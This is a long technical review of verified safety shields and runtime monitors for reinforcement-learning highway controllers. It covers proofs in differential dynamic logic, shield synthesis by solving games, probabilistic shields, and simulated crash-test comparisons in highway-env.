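The car in front on a highway is harder to handle than a stopped obstacle because it can speed up or brake at any moment, including between two decisions of the ego car. Prebet and colleagues used differential dynamic logic to prove a theorem about this situation in the ABZ challenge. This logic describes a system as a program that mixes decisions with continuous motion, and can express that a statement holds after every possible run of the program.

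Their program is a loop. The other car picks any acceleration between its hardest braking and its strongest acceleration. The ego car's controller then makes a decision, though it may skip its turn if less than T seconds have passed since its last one. Finally, both cars move according to the equations of motion. The decisions can come at irregular intervals, but never more than T seconds apart.

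The theorem's main starting condition is that the ego car would stop behind the front car if both braked immediately, the ego car at the minimum rate it can always achieve (b_min) and the front car at its maximum (b_max). If this condition holds, the two cars never collide, however many times the loop runs. KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements in this logic, completed the proof in about 15 seconds, using some 21,000 elementary steps.

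The controller in the model may choose any acceleration that passes a safety condition, and must otherwise brake at b_min or harder. The condition has three cases. Written with braking rates as positive numbers, they are:

| Proposed action | The gap must be greater than |
|---|---|
| Brake at b_min or harder | v_ego²/(2·b_min) − v_front²/(2·b_max) |
| Brake at a gentler rate d and stop before the next decision | v_ego²/(2·d) − v_front²/(2·b_max) |
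| Any other acceleration a | v_ego²/(2·b_min) − v_front²/(2·b_max) + (1 + a/b_min)·(v_ego·T + ½·a·T²) |

In the first case, the formula uses b_min even if the car is currently braking harder, because harder braking isn't guaranteed later. The second case covers very slow cars. A car moving at 3 metres per second and braking at 4 m/s² stops in three-quarters of a second, so only its actual stopping distance of 1.125 metres matters.

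The third case covers idling, accelerating and most cases of gentle braking. Its last term adds the distance the car travels before its next decision, plus the extra braking distance if it is going faster by then. During gentle braking, the acceleration a is negative, so the term is smaller. When a is the maximum acceleration, the whole expression equals the RSS distance.

Between decisions, the proof uses an invariant that replaces T with the time left until the next decision. The guarantee therefore covers every instant of the drive, whereas a check at the end of each cycle could miss a collision partway through.

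The table below applies the condition to an ego car travelling at 30 m/s, with T set to one second and all acceleration and braking limits set to 5 m/s².

| Action | Gap needed if the front car is also at 30 m/s | Gap needed if the vehicle in front has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | More than 0 m | More than 90 m |
| Idle | More than 30 m | More than 120 m |
| Accelerate | More than 65 m | More than 155 m |

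Two cars are travelling at equal speeds, 31 metres apart. The ego car idles for one second while the front car brakes as hard as it can. The gap shrinks to 28.5 metres, and the front car slows to 25 metres per second. If both cars then brake, the ego car needs 27.5 metres more than the front car to stop, so it stops with a metre to spare. "Idle" would fail the check in this second cycle because it now requires a gap of 57.5 metres.

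### Rules that look at the action and rules that don't

Bombarda and colleagues' shield applies the RSS distance whatever action the controller proposes. When both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, it requires a gap of more than 65 metres, even if the controller proposes "idle", which holds the car's speed. Prebet and colleagues' condition allows "idle" at any gap above 30 metres. At gaps between 30 and 65 metres, the shield therefore overrides "idle" without improving safety, at least under the theorem's assumptions.

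Both rules reject "accelerate" in that range and allow "brake". How much they differ in practice depends on how often the controller proposes to idle. The difference disappears at top speed, where Bombarda and colleagues also require a gap of 30 metres.

A rule that checks only the state is simpler and doesn't require knowing what each action does. It also works if the controller's action is hard to translate into an acceleration, as in highway-env.

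### The same theorem for a car in front

Prebet and colleagues also proved the reverse case, in which the ego car is ahead and another car approaches from behind. They describe the road as seen by an observer moving at the speed limit. To this observer, both cars appear to move backwards, and a car that accelerates to the limit appears to brake to a halt. The earlier argument then applies with braking and accelerating swapped, so the fallback is to speed up.

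The model includes only one car besides the ego car. Prebet and colleagues describe this two-car case, with either car in front, as the core question even for roads with several lanes. But an ego car with vehicles both ahead and behind may need to brake for one and accelerate for the other, and the two theorems don't establish which it should do.

### From the proved model to a monitor

The theorem is about an abstract controller that picks accelerations, while a real controller is a neural network or other software. A method called ModelPlex connects the theorem to the real controller by turning the proved model into a formula that a monitor can evaluate.

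Prebet and colleagues explain the check with a toy car whose position p must stay positive. The controller can set the velocity v instantly and makes a decision at least every T seconds. The proved model allows any velocity for which p + T·v is positive. From this model, ModelPlex derives a formula that compares the values before and after a decision. The formula requires that the position is unchanged, that p + T·v is positive for the new velocity, and that the clock has restarted. If p is 10 metres and T is one second, a velocity of −9 m/s passes and −11 m/s fails. The model allows any decision that satisfies the formula, so the proof covers that decision.

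For the highway car, the researchers first had to describe the network, which has three outputs, one each for braking, idling and accelerating. The car takes the action with the largest output, or the slower action if there is a tie. They proved that every move of a model with these three outputs is also a possible move of the original model, so the safety theorem holds for the new model too. Then they used ModelPlex to derive the monitor and simplified the resulting formula. KeYmaera X proved that the short formula is equivalent to the long one under stated assumptions. That proof took 105 seconds, longer than the proof of the safety theorem.

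The simplified monitor always allows "brake", but it allows "idle" and "accelerate" only when they meet the gap conditions above. "Brake" needs no test because the formula assumes the car already satisfies the invariant. If the car does not, the monitor would still approve braking, but without any guarantee.

A verifier can also use the same formula for a proof about the network itself. It searches for any state inside the invariant in which the network's choice would fail the monitor, and the proof succeeds if there is none. Prebet and colleagues applied this method to a network they had trained in highway-env, and the verifier found 14,917 regions of such states in 3.6 hours. The theorem therefore does not cover that network on its own, but it still applies when the monitor is attached.

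### Computing a shield by solving a game

Shield synthesis computes an invariant automatically, whereas people had to find the one in the proof above. Alshiekh and colleagues treat driving as a game between the system, which picks actions, and the environment, which determines what happens in traffic. The environment wins if the game ever reaches an unsafe state.

The method needs two inputs. The first is the safety rule, written as a small state machine that tracks whether the rule has been broken. The second is a simplified model of the environment, with a finite number of states, that lists everything the environment might do. Together they define the possible positions and moves in the game.

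Solving the game means finding all states from which the system can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The standard procedure starts with every safe state and removes any where the environment can make every action lead to an unsafe or already removed state. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states are the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if it keeps the game inside that region.

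A car might approach a stopped vehicle at 10 metres per second and lose 5 metres per second in each one-second cycle of braking. It would cover 7.5 metres in the first cycle and 2.5 metres in the second.

- Round 1 removes gaps of up to 7.5 metres at 10 metres per second, and up to 2.5 metres at 5 metres per second, because there even braking leads to a collision within the cycle.
- Round 2 removes gaps of up to 10 metres at 10 metres per second, because braking from there leads to a state that round 1 removed.
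- Round 3 removes nothing, so the procedure stops.

It has found the braking distance of 10 metres without a formula for it.

The method is most useful when the rule involves time. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield computed from this game, which has 602 states, prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing drains out.

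The countdown for stopping at a yellow light fits the same scheme. A car with too few cycles left to stop is already outside the winning region, so a synthesised shield would have made it brake earlier.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a system with such a shield never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the environment, acting within the model, could then cause a violation that no later action would prevent. Both properties depend on the finite model. A coarse model includes behaviour that real traffic would not show, so the shield blocks more than it needs to, while a finer model has more states and takes longer to solve. Prebet and colleagues avoid this trade-off by reasoning with real numbers and leaving the speeds and braking limits as symbols, but their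 proof took expert work.

### When no action is certain to be safe

A shield of this kind blocks any action that could lead to a crash under the model, however unlikely the crash is. If the model allows a car in the next lane to swerve at any moment, every action close to that car could lead to a crash, and the shield may have no actions left to allow. The alternative is a shield that allows actions with a small probability of a crash.

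Small risks allowed for each action can add up over a drive. If a shield allows any action that adds no more than 0.1% to the risk of a crash, the total could reach nearly 4% over a drive with 40 decisions. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), Heck, Macák and colleagues show that the usual probabilistic shields have this weakness. They block an action when it is much riskier than the safest one available, which does not guarantee any limit on the risk of the whole drive.

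Heck and colleagues also proved that when the permitted risk is zero, a shield can be completely safe and never interfere with a safe controller. For any permitted risk between zero and one, however, there are situations with as few as five states in which no shield can do both.

A coin toss can illustrate their proof. Heads leads to one junction and tails to another, and each junction offers a safe action and an action that always ends in a crash. The permitted risk of a crash is 50%, so a controller may take the fatal action at either junction but not at both. The shield checks only the action at the junction that the car reaches. If it allows the fatal action at both junctions, a controller that takes it at both will always crash. If it blocks the action at either junction, it interferes with an acceptable controller that takes the fatal action only there.

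Heck and colleagues therefore study compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the controller would have behaved as safely as possible on every path not taken, and steps in only when the risk on the actual path exceeds the limit. It never interferes with an acceptable controller, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the other paths, which keeps the total risk within the limit. In their experiments, however, it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

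Some safe shields fall between these two and are as permissive as possible, meaning that allowing one more controller would make them unsafe. In the coin example, such a shield might allow the fatal action only after heads. Heck and colleagues use logs of earlier runs to build shields that approach this ideal. They add permissions one at a time and keep each only if the total risk stays within the limit.

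A shield may add such permissions between runs but not during one. If it added them mid-run, at the junction, it would allow the fatal action after heads because the risk allowance was still unused, and it would allow it after tails for the same reason. Together, the two decisions would make a crash certain, even though each looks safe by itself.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are known, which they seldom are in traffic. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from samples and give each one a range that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield then uses the worst value in each range. As more samples narrow the ranges, the shield becomes less restrictive. In their experiments, an existing kind of shield that used single best estimates sometimes broke the safety limit.

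Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also proved that, for a model with such ranges, their shield admits every safe controller and no unsafe one. This is consistent with the coin-toss result because their controller must also divide its remaining "violation budget", the probability of a crash it may still cause, among the situations that could come next. Before the toss, for example, it might assign the whole budget to heads and none to tails. This tells the shield how much risk the controller has assigned to the outcome that doesn't occur, which the shields of Heck and colleagues can't take into account.

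### What a monitor can enforce at all

Some rules cannot be enforced by any monitor, however good its model. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule. He proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules of the form "never do X". Every violation of such a rule happens at a definite moment, and nothing that follows can undo it.

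"Never cross a solid line" is a safety property, but "eventually let the waiting pedestrian cross" is not, because a monitor can never detect that the car has broken it. However long the pedestrian has waited, the car might still let them cross.

A rule with a deadline, however, such as "Let the pedestrian cross within 30 seconds", is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment. Schneider points out that a monitor still can't enforce a deadline in seconds just by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counted program steps instead, stopping the program would be enough.

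*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this observation into a general condition. It separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A rule is enforceable only if every violation comes from an action the monitor can prevent. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing the login. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because the violation occurs when the clock ticks past the deadline, and the monitor can't prevent that tick.

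Like clock ticks, the movements of other cars are events that the ego car's shield can't prevent. "Never collide" is a safety property, but another driver may cause a collision, so the shield can enforce the rule only under assumptions about other drivers, such as a limit on how hard the car in front can brake.

Schneider's monitor stops the system, but a shield has to replace the action, because a car at 30 metres per second needs six seconds to come to rest and the traffic keeps moving meanwhile. Schneider regards replacement as much the same as stopping, but notes that some rules leave no acceptable step to substitute. An invariant solves this problem by guaranteeing that the fallback is always acceptable. Because a shield can insert actions, it can also meet a deadline such as "stop within ten seconds" by starting to brake early enough.

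Schneider also shows that enforcing a stricter rule enforces any weaker rule that follows from it, but forbids some harmless behaviour. Driving shields rely on this when they enforce "keep enough room to brake" to ensure "never collide". He further shows that several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once. This works when each monitor can only stop the system, but two shields that replace actions can conflict, for instance if one brakes for the car ahead and the other accelerates because of the car behind.

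### Two meanings of "verified"

Bombarda and colleagues verified their enforcer too, but what they proved is very different from the theorem of Prebet and colleagues. They used a model checker, a program that tests whether a statement holds in every state a model can reach. For the version with the brake and speed-up rules, it confirmed three statements:

- If the gap is at or below the RSS distance, the enforcer's next output is "slower".
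- If the gap exceeds the RSS distance by more than the chosen margin, the next output is "faster".
- If the gap is in between, the next output is the controller's own action.

The three statements that Bombarda and colleagues call invariants describe the enforcer's output, not how the cars move after the action. They do not include a guarantee that the car never collides. If someone replaced the RSS distance with a constant of one metre, all three would still be true, and the car would crash.

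Proofs like these can show that a rule has a missing case, that two rules conflict, or that the code doesn't do what its author intended. The Isabelle theorems of Rizaldi and colleagues, which link the monitoring code to the definitions of lanes and distances, have a similar role. But calling a shield "formally verified" could mean that it has this kind of proof or one that includes the motion of the cars, and only the second kind can rule out collisions. Bombarda and colleagues say that their enforcer isn't guaranteed to reach a safe state in every situation, and they rely on simulation to test how well it prevents crashes.

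### What the proofs take for granted

Even a theorem about collisions holds only for the world that its model describes. The induction assumes that the car starts in a safe state, but traffic can put it back in an unsafe one. If the ego car is travelling at 30 metres per second and another car cuts in 10 metres ahead at 25 metres per second, the ego car would need a gap of more than 27.5 metres to satisfy the invariant. The theorem doesn't rule out a collision until the gap is large enough again.

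The assumed braking limits must also be correct. If the ego car can count on only 4 m/s² while the car in front might brake at 8 m/s², then at equal speeds of 30 metres per second the ego car needs a gap of more than 56 metres, even if it brakes immediately. A front car that hits something stops much faster than its brakes allow, which violates the assumed limit. When Prebet and colleagues checked their network with more than two cars, they ruled this out by assuming that each car further ahead was faster than the one behind it.

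The monitor also needs the positions of the other cars. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* explains that a robot with a limited view in an unfamiliar place can't, in general, guarantee that no collision will happen. The paper's weaker guarantee is that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs. That makes sense for a slow robot among pedestrians, but a car stopped in a highway lane is a hazard.

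The program that evaluates the formula can also introduce errors, because the theorem applies to exact real numbers and a computer rounds them. A tool called VeriPhy can generate monitoring code with provably correct arithmetic, but Prebet and colleagues ran their simulations with an ordinary Python version, which lacks that guarantee.

For synthesised shields, the corresponding assumption is that the environment stays within the model. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game in which any environment behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the system. This makes it possible to compute a shield, but that shield is not designed to handle such behaviour.

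A monitor can check some of these premises while the car is driving. One method that Prebet and colleagues use is designed to apply the safety check only when traffic behaves as the model predicts. The highway-env simulator departed from the model so often that this test would have switched the shield off in most situations. The researchers therefore reduced the test to checking that the car is still inside the invariant.

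## Crash tests of monitors on a simulated highway

Highway-env often differs from the models used in proofs, so even a monitor backed by a proof needs to be tested in the simulator. The usual experiment runs the same controller many times with and without the monitor, then compares how often it crashes. The road and the way the other cars drive stay the same, while the exact traffic varies at random. With enough runs, a large difference in crashes can be attributed to the monitor.

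### A shield with fixed distances

Fabian Vu and Michael Leuschel, two organisers of the ABZ challenge, ran such an experiment with Jannik Dunkelau before the challenge existed. They published it in 2024, and Vu's *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (2025) gives the details. The team wrote the rules in B, a formal language for modelling software. In each control cycle, the tool ProB evaluated the rules and acted as a pre-shield.

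The rules for the three-lane road use fixed distances:

- The shield blocks "faster" when the car in front is less than 40 metres away, and "idle" when it is less than 30 metres away.
- It blocks a lane change if a car on that side is within 10 metres ahead or behind, if a slower car is 10 to 30 metres ahead, or if a faster one is 10 to 20 metres behind.
- It blocks "slower" only if the car in front is less than 10 metres away and a lane change is possible.

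The team trained two controllers, one with the simulator's default rewards and one with twice the penalty for a collision and twice the reward for driving in the right lane. Each controller drove 1,000 runs of up to 60 seconds with the shield and 1,000 without it.

| Controller | Shield | Runs with a crash | Average distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rewards | Off | 54.6% | 876 m | 23.4 m/s |
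| Default rewards | On | 8.2% | 1,213 m | 21.5 m/s |
| Higher penalty | Off | 21.5% | 1,117 m | 21.1 m/s |
| Higher penalty | On | 2.6% | 1,238 m | 21.0 m/s |

The shield reduced crashes more than the change in rewards did, and the two together worked best. Shielded cars drove more slowly but got further, because a crash ends the run. In this experiment, they also earned more reward, the measure the controller was trained on.

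When Vu and his co-authors examined the recorded runs of the higher-penalty controller, they found that almost all of its remaining crashes happened when the ego car was already at the minimum speed of 20 metres per second and the car in front was slower still. The action "slower" was available but had no further effect. Lowering the minimum to 19 metres per second did not solve the problem, because the ego car then sometimes fell behind all the other traffic and drove on alone, which avoided collisions but left nothing to test.

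The fixed distances also ignore speed. When both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with a one-second cycle and acceleration and braking limits of 5 m/s², the proved condition of Prebet and colleagues allows "faster" only above 65 metres, while the ProB rule allows it from 40 metres. Vu's thesis then tests shields based on the RSS distance and reports that they improve safety.

### The Asmeta enforcer

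Bombarda and colleagues tested their enforcer on the two agents that the ABZ organisers supplied, a base agent and an adversarial agent trained to crash. On the single-lane road, they compared driving without an enforcer to driving with each of three versions: the "super safe" rule, the ordinary brake rule, and the brake rule combined with the speed-up rule. On the three-lane road, they tested one version, which adds the keep-right rule to the brake and speed-up rules. They ran each combination 50 times at one decision per second and 50 times at two decisions per second.

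The team extended the challenge's standard 40-second runs to 100 seconds to measure how the base agent's driving on the single-lane road got worse over time.

Without the enforcer there were 210 crashes in 400 runs, and with it there was one in 800. The breakdown is more informative than the total:

| Road and agent | Crashes without enforcer | Crashes with enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Single lane, base | 0 of 100 runs | 0 of 300 runs |
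| Single lane, adversarial | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Three lanes, base | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Three lanes, adversarial | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The adversarial agent caused 200 of the 210 crashes. It crashed in every run without the enforcer, and on the single-lane road it did so after an average of only 80 metres. The enforcer did very well in this hard test, but the headline figure mostly measures how well it restrains a driver that is trying to crash.

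The base agent's three-lane results are the relevant ones for a controller that is trying to drive well. The agent crashed ten times without the enforcer and never with it. If the enforcer made no difference, all ten crashes would occur in the runs without it by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. On the single-lane road, the base agent never crashed, so the enforcer had no crashes to prevent.

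Even with no crashes in 50 runs, the true crash rate could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The one crash with the enforcer on happened at one decision per second, when the limited observation of nearby cars hid the car ahead until late. Bombarda and colleagues ran the same agent and enforcer another 50 times at two decisions per second and saw no crashes, though they acknowledge that rare failures may still be possible. Without an enforcer, the base agent did no better with faster decisions. On three lanes, it crashed four times at one decision per second and six times at two.

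The three-lane enforcer always used all its rules together, so the experiment can't show which of them prevented the ten crashes. On the single-lane road, comparing the versions shows how individual rules affect the car's progress.

### What the rules cost in distance

The figures below are averages for the single-lane road at one decision per second. An override is a decision in which the enforcer changed the agent's action.

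| Version | Base agent: distance | Base agent: overrides | Adversarial agent: distance | Adversarial agent: overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 0.97 km | – | 0.08 km (crashed) | – |
| "Super safe" rule | 0.08 km | 15% | 1.34 km | 63% |
| Brake rule | 0.89 km | 21% | 1.47 km | 51% |
| Brake and speed-up rules | 1.44 km | 40% | 1.47 km | 51% |

The "super safe" rule brought the base agent almost to a standstill. This rule always requires the gap that a car at top speed would need behind a stationary one. According to Prebet and colleagues, the supplied agents can set target speeds of up to 40 metres per second. With that as the top speed, a one-second reaction time and limits of 5 m/s² on acceleration and braking, the required gap is 40 + 2.5 + 202.5 = 245 metres. The enforcer receives no data on cars more than 200 metres away, so it brakes whenever it detects a car ahead. Even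 at two decisions per second, the required gap is 201.25 metres, still just out of range.

The threshold in the experiment was probably longer than that. Bombarda and colleagues take their limits from the challenge specification and note that the safe gap can exceed the observable range even with an almost instant reaction. At 40 m/s, this is only possible if the assumed braking is weaker than 4 m/s², since a car that brakes at 5 m/s² stops within 160 metres.

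The rule only partly explains why the base agent covered just 80 metres. The agent itself slows to a stop on an empty road. After about 15 seconds' worth of overrides, the car ahead had presumably moved out of range, so the enforcer, which is active only when it detects a car in front, stopped intervening. The adversarial agent always tries to speed up, so under the same rule it covered 1.34 km, almost 17 times as far. The base agent's override rate of 15% was the lowest in the table because its own actions kept it still for the rest of the run, so a low rate doesn't show that a rule is mild.

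Crash counts alone don't distinguish the "super safe" rule from the ordinary brake rule in single-lane runs, because neither had any crashes. The brake rule reduced the base agent's distance by only about 8%. At two decisions per second, the reduction almost disappeared, and the agent drove 0.98 km with the rule and 0.99 km without an enforcer. The shorter reaction time reduces the required gap, and overrides fell from 21% to 16%.

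With the speed-up rule added, the base agent drove 1.44 km, about 50% farther than it did without an enforcer. The enforcer overrode 40% of the agent's decisions. The rule is useful because it corrects the agent's tendency to slow down for no reason, but it has little to do with safety.

At one decision per second, the keep-right rule unexpectedly reduced the distance the base agent drove in the right-hand lane from 1.79 to 1.34 km, although the agent's total distance rose slightly. Bombarda and colleagues explain that the agent had learned to prefer the right lane, while the enforcer moves right only when that lane is completely free. The other rules can also block moves to the right. If the agent chooses to move right but the enforcer detects a car far ahead in that lane, the speed-up rule can replace the lane change with "faster".

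### Overrides and rescues

On the single-lane road, the brake rule overrode the base agent in about a fifth of its decisions, yet the same agent never crashed in 100 runs without an enforcer. Many of these overrides were probably false rejections, which block safe actions rather than prevent crashes.

The RSS distance protects against a front car braking as hard as it can, which rarely happens in highway-env. An override that was unnecessary in these runs might have prevented a crash if the front car had braked. The override rate alone doesn't show which overrides would help in such an emergency. Testing this would require returning to the moment of each override, letting the original action through, and trying several behaviours of the car in front.

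### Computing time

The enforcer's largest average overhead was 6.07 seconds of computing per run, at two decisions per second. That is about 30 milliseconds for each of 200 decisions, or 6% of a half-second control cycle. Most of the setup is heavier than it needs to be, since each check includes a web request to the program that executes the rules. Converting the observations back into metres takes extra time, roughly 20 to 30% of the overhead.

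Bombarda and colleagues consider the overhead negligible, which is fair for a car that decides twice a second. But they report averages, and a shield in a moving car would need every check to finish in time. The overhead also matters more if the shield runs during training, when the simulator can run faster than real time. Vu trained each controller for 20,000 steps in under 15 minutes, and a 30-millisecond check at each step would add ten minutes.

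### Searching for a violation in each cycle

The ranked shield of Duong Dinh Tran and colleagues, which enforces the two-second TTC limit, replaces the fixed if-then rules with a search. Its formal model contains the positions and speeds of the ego car and surrounding vehicles, and equations for how they move. A full model check would take far too long for a moving car, so the shield searches only from the latest observation. It also limits the depth of the search, because it checks again in the next cycle. The team calls this online model checking.

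The team tested the shield with several agents on one-lane and three-lane roads. FOMAAD reports qualitatively that the shield effectively prevented collisions and improved compliance with the two-second rule, with minimal loss of driving efficiency. To assess that loss, the team measured the distance travelled and how often the shield approved speeding up and moving to the right. Separate approval rates for each action usefully supplement a single override rate, since a shield could allow most actions and still block nearly every attempt to accelerate.

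The result doesn't show whether the two-second rule is strict enough. As the example with the car at 30 metres per second showed, the rule can allow an action that leaves the car too close to a stopped vehicle to brake in time. A shield with this weakness could still prevent every collision in highway-env if the cars in front seldom stop suddenly, so testing the rule requires traffic in which they do.

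### A front car that brakes hard

In the simulator's default setting, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula developed to study congestion. They adjust to the traffic ahead and rarely make emergency stops. Prebet and colleagues created a braking test in which the front car makes an emergency stop and the ego car can brake only at the weakest rate that the specification guarantees.

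The controller was a network that the team had trained in the default traffic. They tested it alone, with a fallback shield and with a pre-shield. Both shields use the condition from the team's safety theorem. Every run started in a state from which braking could still prevent a crash, and each combination had 1,000 runs. Prebet and colleagues presented the full results at the conference:

| Traffic | Measure | Network alone | Fallback shield | Pre-shield |
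|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Default | Average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Front car brakes hard | Crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Front car brakes hard | Average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

The network looked flawless in default traffic. When the car in front braked hard, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a shield but never crashed with either shield. In training, the network had rarely met an emergency stop and had always had full braking power.

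The theorem predicts this zero for the chosen starting states. The experiment adds evidence that the shield's code works and that the simulator stays close enough to the model for the guarantee to apply, at least in these runs. This was worth checking because the team used an ordinary Python program without verified arithmetic.

The verifier had found thousands of regions of states in which the network's choice violates the condition. Prebet and colleagues used these regions to choose starting states for simulator runs. In default traffic, they found 538 crashes, where 1,000 random runs had produced none. Braking could have prevented all 538. With a front car that braked hard, they found 3,593 crashes.

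They then trained a smaller network in harsher traffic, where other cars had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control round. This network had no crashes in 1,000 unshielded runs of the braking test, although the test was easier than before because the ego car had its full brakes. The verifier still found unsafe states, and drives starting from them led to 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car. A small share came from the simulator's coarse time steps, but the network caused nearly all the rest. Random tests mostly cover situations that the simulator generates often, so they can miss serious failures in rare ones.

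### Braking or taking the next-best action

Both of Prebet and colleagues' shields prevented every crash, but the car drove differently under each. The pre-shield selected "idle" in 6.3% of time steps, and the fallback shield never did.

The gap conditions explain how this can happen. In the earlier example with both cars at 30 metres per second, a gap of 50 metres is enough for "idle" but not for "faster". If the network ranks "faster" first and "idle" second, the pre-shield holds the car's speed, while the fallback shield brakes. The fallback shield can idle only if the network ranks "idle" first, and apparently the network never did so when "idle" would have passed the check.

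In default traffic, the fallback shield lost about 5% of the reward through unnecessary braking, while the pre-shield matched the unshielded network. When the front car braked hard, the two shields earned the same reward. This makes sense because there are usually few actions to choose from in an emergency, and braking is the right one anyway.

Some of the difference in behaviour could come from when each shield is active. The pre-shield applies its check only while the car is inside the invariant. The simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range, which would have switched the shield off, so the team had to relax the speed limits in that test.

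In the Asmeta results with the ordinary brake rule, the enforcer overrode the adversarial agent in 51 of 100 decisions at one decision per second, and in 101 of 200 at two per second. These counts were the same in all 50 runs. The car probably alternated between "faster" and "slower", much like the car with the fallback shield in the first worked example, which would explain the counts.

A pre-shield avoids this only if the controller's second choice is sensible. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) observe in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that existing shields commonly pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback, and so ignore how the choice affects later performance. Their shield uses simulated safe futures to update the values the controller assigns to its actions.

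### Why the crash counts can't be ranked

The experiments all use highway-env, but they differ too much for their results to show which monitor is best.

| | ProB | Asmeta | KeYmaera X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes | 3 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| Controllers | Two trained by the team | The organisers' base and adversarial agents | One trained by the team |
| Runs per configuration | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Starting states | Generated by the simulator | Generated by the simulator | Only those where braking can prevent a crash |
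| Effect of "slower" | Lower target speed, minimum 20 m/s | Lower target speed | Direct braking |
| Crashes without shield | 54.6% and 21.5% | 5% (base), 100% (adversarial) | 0% (default), 99.6% (hard braking) |
| Crashes with shield | 8.2% and 2.6% | 0% (base), 0.25% (adversarial) | 0% in both |

A shield can prevent only the crashes that the controller would otherwise have, so it can achieve a larger reduction when the controller is bad. The ProB shield also had to work with a car that couldn't slow below 20 metres per second, a limit that the KeYmaera X shields didn't have. The KeYmaera X tests excluded any start in which a crash was unavoidable, while the other two teams didn't exclude such starts.

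Crash rates also depend on the length of the runs. A car that crashes in 2.6% of 60-second runs would crash in about 4.3% of 100-second runs if the risk stayed constant. A fair ranking would require testing every shield with the same controller, in the same traffic, and from the same starting states. Prebet and colleagues' comparison of their own two shields comes closest.

These percentages do not estimate crash rates on real roads. In Vu's best configuration, the car crashed about once every 48 km, which would be far too dangerous for a real car. The Asmeta enforcer had one crash in roughly 1,075 km of simulated driving, most of it with agents and rules that no manufacturer would use. Converting such figures to a road rate would require knowing how often real drivers brake hard or cut in, and how often real sensors miss a car. In the simulator, the experimenter sets these frequencies. Changing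 how the front car drove raised the same unshielded network's crashes from 0 to 996 in 1,000 runs.

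## Experiments on looking further ahead than the next action

The shields of Prebet and colleagues check one control cycle at a time, and they prevented every crash in their tests because the condition they check allows for the braking that may follow. Other monitors predict several cycles of driving before they check an action, and the number of cycles is called the look-ahead horizon. A longer horizon can reveal a problem earlier, but it takes more computing time and depends on assumptions about traffic further in the future. If those assumptions are too pessimistic, the monitor blocks safe actions.

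### Repeating the action or braking after it

To predict several cycles ahead, a monitor has to assume something about what the car does after the proposed action. It can assume that the car repeats the action until the end of the horizon, or that the car takes the action once and then uses the fallback.

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second, can brake at 5 m/s², and is 125 metres from a stopped obstacle. The controller proposes "idle". After one second of idling, 95 metres remain and the car needs 90 to stop, so the action is safe. A monitor that simulates five seconds of idling predicts that the car will cover 150 metres and crash, so it rejects the action. This is a false rejection, because the car can still brake in time after the first second.

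A four-second horizon would give the right answer here, since the car covers only 120 metres in that time. But this works only at 30 metres per second:

| Speed | Gap needed to idle for one second and then brake | Gap needed to idle for four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 80 m |
| 30 m/s | 120 m | 120 m |
| 40 m/s | 200 m | 160 m |

At 20 metres per second, the four-second test blocks "idle" at gaps between 60 and 80 metres, even though idling is safe there. At 40 metres per second, it allows "idle" at gaps between 160 and 200 metres, even though one second later the car can no longer stop in time. No fixed number of repetitions is right at every speed. Repeating the action makes more sense for a monitor that only issues warnings, because then no shield will brake if the controller keeps proposing the same action.

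Taking the action once and then falling back is known as model predictive shielding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes a shield that predicts the state after the controller's action and checks whether the fallback can keep the system safe from there. According to *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the shield simulates the fallback for N steps and tests whether the system reaches a state in which it can remain safely, such as a standstill for a braking car.

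A short horizon makes a shield overcautious if the car must reach a standstill within it, and dangerous if there is no such requirement. A car at 30 metres per second needs six seconds to stop, so a shield that has the requirement but simulates only three seconds of braking would reject "idle" even if the road were clear for a kilometre. Now suppose there is no requirement and an obstacle is 115 metres away. If the car idles for a second before braking, it crashes about 5.6 seconds from now. A monitor that checks only the next five seconds would miss the collision and allow the action.

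### Searching through several future decisions

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that computes, for each available action, the lowest possible probability of breaking the rule within the next k steps, assuming the system makes the safest available choice at every later decision. This shield is more permissive than one that tests a single fallback, because any way of avoiding a violation counts. For a car, that could be changing lanes in one situation and braking in another.

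The researchers warn that if a danger lies more than k steps ahead, the system can still reach a state in which every action is risky. They recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between two neighbouring decisions. For the car 115 metres from the obstacle, with one-second steps, k would need to be at least six.

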